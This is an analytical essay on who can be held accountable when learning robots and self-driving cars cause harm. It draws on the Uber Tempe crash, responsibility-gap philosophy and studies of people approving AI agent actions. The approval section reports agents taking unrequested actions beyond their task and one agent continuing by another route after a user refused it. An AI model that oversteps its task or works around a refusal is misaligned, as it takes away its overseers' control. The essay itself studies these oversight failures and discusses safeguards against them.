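The cases give some support to the idea that courts and regulators can hold people to account without a full causal explanation. They do not test it fully, because investigators had at least part of an explanation each time. They also do not show how often each outcome occurs. All four became prominent because someone died or was badly hurt, or because children were at risk. Many lesser incidents may have ended in private settlements with no published findings.

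### Modular software and single networks

Investigators could explain so much because the software worked in stages and produced intermediate results that people could read. Uber's system detected an object, labelled it, predicted its path and then planned the car's movements. The log recorded each result, so the NTSB could find the point where the system began treating a woman who was walking steadily as a stationary "unknown object". The findings about the other cars also rely on such results. Exponent could report that Cruise's software had the wrong location for the impact, and Waymo that its software had wrongly determined that its cars were in a bus's way.

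The NTSB's timeline shows when the label changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", but not which details in the sensor data caused the change. If a trained network does the labelling, explaining its choice is the same problem as explaining any other learned policy. Modular software still narrows the search to one part of the system, and investigators can read the programmed rules between modules.

A car driven by a single trained network may have no such stages. Its developers train the network to turn camera images directly into a path for the car or into steering and braking, as Tesla has done in newer versions of its driving software. If such a car had hit the woman in Tempe, its log might have contained the images and the driving commands, with no label for her or prediction of her path in between. Developers can also train the network to produce labels, but the car's path may not depend on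 them, as the tests of written explanations in driving models showed.

Much of the Tempe evidence would still have existed if a single network had driven the car. Investigators would have had the car's speed, the video of the driver, the streaming records, the decision to use one operator and the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking. They could also have rerun the network on the recorded images with the bicycle edited out to see whether the car would have braked. But there would probably have been no written rule discarding the tracking history for engineers to find and rewrite. Uber would have had to retrain the network on more examples of people crossing away from crosswalks, then rely on tests to find out whether the fault was gone.

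## Whether the people on record can answer for what the robot did

The safety driver convicted after the Tempe crash broke a rule she could easily have kept. In the warehouse case, the supplier's safety manager, the site manager and the remote assistant are all on record, but each could say they had no way of knowing that version 7 would fail to brake. If that excuse is good for all of them, the record may be complete and still include no one it would be fair to blame.

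### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines make this excuse a good one. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator how the machine will behave. The operator answers for any harm if the machine follows the manual, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. Matthias's argument that this arrangement fails for learning machines runs roughly as follows:

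1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. The designers of a neural network do not write its rules and cannot read them afterwards, so they cannot check them for errors.
3. Once the machine is in use, its surroundings shape what it learns, and the designers can no longer predict its behaviour.
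4. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. They are a condition of learning and not a defect that better work would have removed.
5. Operators often cannot supervise the machine, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
6. Some harms therefore occur for which neither the designers nor the operators are responsible.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap and expects it to widen because society will not give up such machines. In one of his examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed the dog to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

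The argument fits some learning robots better than others. A robot that keeps learning in the aisles resembles the galloping dog. If the supplier instead fixes the weights before each release, it can test exactly the version that will run. The supplier still cannot foresee every movement, but it has far more control than step 3 implies.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could answer for it. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns can make choices they did not foresee. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders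 to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow limits this conclusion to machines that act on something like their own beliefs and goals. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were more like artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that miss their target. A learned policy that turns camera images into movements seems more like an artillery shell than a child soldier. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

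### Answering for a risk

People can often predict that accidents will happen even when they cannot predict a particular one. Suppose tests suggest that version 7 fails to brake in one of every 100,000 encounters with people, and the supplier's robots meet people 10,000 times a day. The safety manager can then expect a failure about every ten days.

Matthias objects that statistics of this kind do not rule out errors, so they cannot settle who is responsible for one. That is true of an individual failure, but the safety manager decided to release a policy with that failure rate. A forum can ask why the rate was acceptable and whether the supplier could have lowered it, for instance by keeping the robots in slow mode. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

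*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises two related replies from other philosophers. Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap can arise only from people's decisions about how to build and use a machine. Sven Nyholm regards a machine's actions as a joint effort with the people who start, supervise and manage it, and argues that these people therefore remain responsible.

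These replies are weaker if the estimated failure rate was badly wrong. The safety manager then answers for the quality of the tests, which may have been as good as anyone could reasonably expect.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the robot does. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing accept this "blank check" responsibility in exchange for the prestige of an office. The person need not have caused the harm in any other way. According to Lima and colleagues, some makers of self-driving cars have made a similar promise about accidents.

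Such a promise identifies someone who must answer, and if a company makes it, the injured person also knows whom to ask for compensation. It is a poor basis for punishment, because volunteering to take the blame does not make an innocent person guilty. Someone with no power over the robots could also be paid to sign as a scapegoat. Requiring the signer to have high standing helps prevent this, provided that the signer's office includes the authority to take the robots out of service.

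### Commanders and employers

Armies and firms already hold people accountable for conduct they did not predict. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by troops under his or her effective control. This applies only if the commander knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them dealt with.

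Command responsibility does not fit robots well, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one. It would also excuse a commander who could not have been expected to know. The idea behind it is still useful when a supplier should have known of a danger. If another warehouse had reported that robots running version 7 drove at people, a supplier that left the update in place could no longer call the next accident unforeseeable.

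In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. To apply this rule to a robot, a court would need a test to replace the employee's negligence, such as whether a careful human driver would have braked. The rule decides who bears the cost, but an employer who pays may have done nothing wrong and so may not deserve blame.

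Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can require somebody to pay without fault, and people can answer for risks they knew about or should have investigated. That leaves the case where everyone took proper care and the policy failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, so nobody deserves punishment for the injury. Matthias accepts the same result for an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars because a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay prevented the technician from steering around it. He says society treats this as an accident and shares the cost. In the warehouse, however, a firm exposes workers to the risk every day and profits from it, which is a good reason to make the firm pay instead of society.

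### Whether accountability requires an explanation

Even if the right people come forward, they may be unable to explain what the robot did. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as one of three tools for holding AI systems to account. An explanation shows how particular factors affected one decision. The other two tools are empirical evidence, such as an accident rate, which measures a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees, which are proofs that the system follows certain rules.

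Each tool has limits. A proof requires a complete formal description of the problem, which nobody has for a busy warehouse. An accident rate can show that a robot is safer than a human driver, but it cannot establish blame for a particular collision. Explanations take time and money to produce, and requiring them may lead developers to reject a more accurate system.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore ask when a decision-maker owes an explanation. They find three conditions in ordinary social practice: the decision affected someone else, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is reason to suspect that it was. An unexpected result can be reason enough, as when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. The warehouse accident meets all three conditions. But even in serious cases, the law does not always require an explanation. Strict product liability makes the manufacturer's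 reasons irrelevant, and juries do not have to explain their verdicts.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommends holding AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people, and says this would usually be feasible. An investigator could change one input, such as an applicant's income, and see whether the decision changed. The paper expects more difficulty with self-driving cars, because their inputs are not ready-made concepts like income. Later tests of explanations for learned policies have confirmed this.

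Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general rule that AI must be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. He would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but would not demand a justification for her dancing. The answer also has to be a reason that someone can evaluate, such as "He took my toy", rather than a description of how her arm moved.

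Robbins holds that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that person could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead. His view is much stricter than the conclusion a supplier might like to draw, that it only has to justify results and can leave the network unexplained.

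This argument is more convincing for loans than for robots. A lender can list acceptable reasons for refusing a loan and read the applicant's income from a form. A warehouse can also state an acceptable reason for braking, that a person is ahead, but it still needs a trained network because it is very hard to write rules by hand that recognise a person in a camera image. Robbins's concern does support fitting a separate scanner that can stop the robot by a simple rule, so that the most dangerous decision does not depend on the network alone.

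Robbins wants the explanation to go to the person using the system, who can then accept or overrule its decision. Others give more weight to the people harmed. Sparrow says that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct should almost always have a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. But an injured worker might need an explanation to find out whether anyone was to blame, and so whether she is entitled to demand one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only a reason to suspect a mistake.

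The people on the warehouse record can give her their own reasons. The site manager can say why clearing a backlog seemed worth the extra speed, and the safety manager can say why the braking tests seemed sufficient. These reasons may be much of what she wants to know, especially if she suspects that the firm traded her safety for faster deliveries, but they do not explain why the robot drove on.

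### How explanations can shift blame

Explaining the robot's action can also make it harder to hold people to account. Lima and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a decision may shift blame away from designers in two ways. People may blame the system, because appearing to give reasons makes it seem more like an agent that acted deliberately. An explanation that mentions what the affected person could have done differently may also suggest that she was in control. For example, a supplier that reports only that the robot would have stopped for an orange vest draws attention to the worker's clothes, although she had no say in how the robot detects people.

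Lima and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies of blame, not on an experiment of their own. Some of those studies found that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems give explanations, so it is uncertain how much an explanation adds. People may misplace blame in either case. Cooper and colleagues recall that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of their paper, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, where the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions.

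### Approvals without real scrutiny

An authorisation record avoids some of these problems because it concerns people, who can have reasons and answer questions about them. But it is a good substitute only if the people who signed had considered what they were approving. Recent evidence from software agents suggests that many people do not consider what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. In a more informative test, described by the software vendor Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked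 89%. Anthropic published its data to support a switch from manual to automatic review, so it had an interest in the comparison.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read a plan for a whole task more carefully than a request for a single step.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

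| How the assistant got permission | Unrequested actions put to the user | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| The user set standing rules beforehand | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

People in the last group could have blocked whole categories of action in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Some approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The simulation also had no real stakes. Still, all three groups reported high control, so supervisors' feeling in control is weak evidence that their supervision works.

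Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Users had allowed every action automatically in 80 of them, and in 31 the request contained too little information for an informed decision. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The site manager had the same conflict between clearing a backlog and keeping a speed limit that protected people.

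*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft has argued for referring only uncertain or high-impact actions to people.

All this evidence concerns software, and people may supervise robots differently. A remote assistant who can see a worker on camera may take more care than a programmer approving a command. But the assistant may also have less time, and nobody can undo a collision. An operator could test how carefully its assistants approve requests by recording how long each approval took and occasionally inserting a simulated request that they should refuse. If assistants approved most of these, their approval of real requests would be little evidence that they had considered them properly.

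### The moral crumple zone

Even a person who signs carefully may have little control over what the robot does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person near a machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the firms behind it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites Elish's work as a warning against blaming the visible operator when effective control lies elsewhere.

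An authorisation record can make this worse. In the warehouse, the last entry before the impact belongs to the remote assistant, who was supervising and did not stop the robot. If the supplier also required the assistant to confirm every trip, the record would show the assistant's confirmation for each trip that ended in an accident, but the assistant would have no more control over the brakes.

The same record can also protect the assistant by showing that no alert arrived, but only if it goes back far enough to identify who decided when the robot should raise one. The Uber driver had neglected her task, but she was also the only person convicted for a crash that the company's choices had helped cause.

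### Too many contributors

Tracing the record back to the supplier raises the problem of many hands, which Cooper and colleagues describe at four levels: no single person makes all of a company's decisions about its software, separate teams build different parts, the software depends on other firms' software, and the fault may lie in the hardware or in how it interacts with the software. Machine learning adds people who define the task, collect the data, and choose, train, evaluate and monitor the model. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company. If that company never stated the limits of appropriate use, it may share the blame for a failure in a warehouse it didn't know about.

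Cooper and colleagues think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing harm through these stages. Good records would help, but an investigator could know what everyone contributed and still find that no contribution was faulty.

Hill describes how a decision can go wrong even though each contributor did competent work. As information passes through an organisation, people may drop the warnings attached to it, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". Suppose an engineer writes that version 7 passed its braking tests, but that nobody tested it with people stepping out from between shelves. The safety manager reads a summary that gives the result without the warning. The technician hears only that the safety manager approved version 7. Every statement is true, but nobody who could stop the installation knows about the missing test.

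Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", meaning the difference between what someone would need to know to justify a decision and what the person authorising it can find out, understand and challenge. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. Hill suggests checking an authorisation record by comparing the engineer's original report with what the safety manager had on the screen.

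### What a signature needs

Hill argues that a person who signs for an action authorises it only if they know about the relevant uncertainties and have a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse it, and if a forum is entitled to ask them for an account. Given Matthias's and Sparrow's concerns about speed, the person must also have enough time to judge. These conditions are much easier to meet for some decisions about a robot than for others.

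| Condition | A single movement | High speed for one trip | Release of a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Nobody knows how the policy will respond to the next image | The camera view and the version's record in that aisle | Test results and a list of what nobody tested |
| Time | A fraction of a second | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks |
| Power to refuse | None before the robot moves | Real, if the assistant can leave slow mode on without penalty | Real, if the safety manager can delay the release |
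| A forum | It can question only those who made earlier decisions | It can question the assistant | It can question the safety manager |

A robot that chooses ten actions a second makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour shift. At two seconds each, approving them all would take a person 160 hours. A person therefore cannot approve every movement, and any record of such approvals would contain signatures for choices the signer had not reviewed.

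Watching the robot and stopping it when necessary is more realistic, but it often fails the condition of time. If the robot travels at 2 metres per second and the remote assistant needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react, the robot covers 3 metres before it begins to brake. Sparrow expected the same pressure in air combat, where the time available for a decision may become too short for a person to make one. He also pointed out that a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. A remote assistant who relies on the robot's alerts is in a similar position.

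Hill allows for automated decisions by placing authority earlier, when someone approves the objectives, thresholds and permissions within which the system acts. For the warehouse robot, that means approving its release, site and speed limits. The people who sign these approvals can have time to decide and useful information. They can know how often the policy failed in tests, under what conditions, and which conditions the tests left out, though not how it will respond to every image. They can therefore answer for the limits they set, but not for each movement within them. If the policy keeps learning after they sign, their information goes out of date, and someone has to decide when they must review the policy again.

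Whether someone can refuse depends on the organisation as well as the software. A site manager may be allowed to keep slow mode on but lose a bonus if orders are late. A technician may have no choice about installing an update. A refusal must also change what the machine does. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests but saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusal. In a robot, the speed controller should enforce a refusal directly so that the learned policy cannot work around it.

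Of the conditions for accountability, a record is least able to supply the forum, meaning someone outside the chain of approvals who can read the record, question the signers and impose consequences. The signers must also be free to answer. If the safety manager's contract forbids discussing test results, or the only forum is the supplier's own management, the worker may know who signed but get no answers. Hill adds that what people answer for should be proportionate to their influence and control, so the supplier, not the assistant, would face the hardest questions.

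Hill suggests that when a signer cannot get adequate information, limiting the commitment or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than adding documents. In the warehouse, this would have meant leaving the robot in slow mode until someone had tested version 7 in aisle 4.
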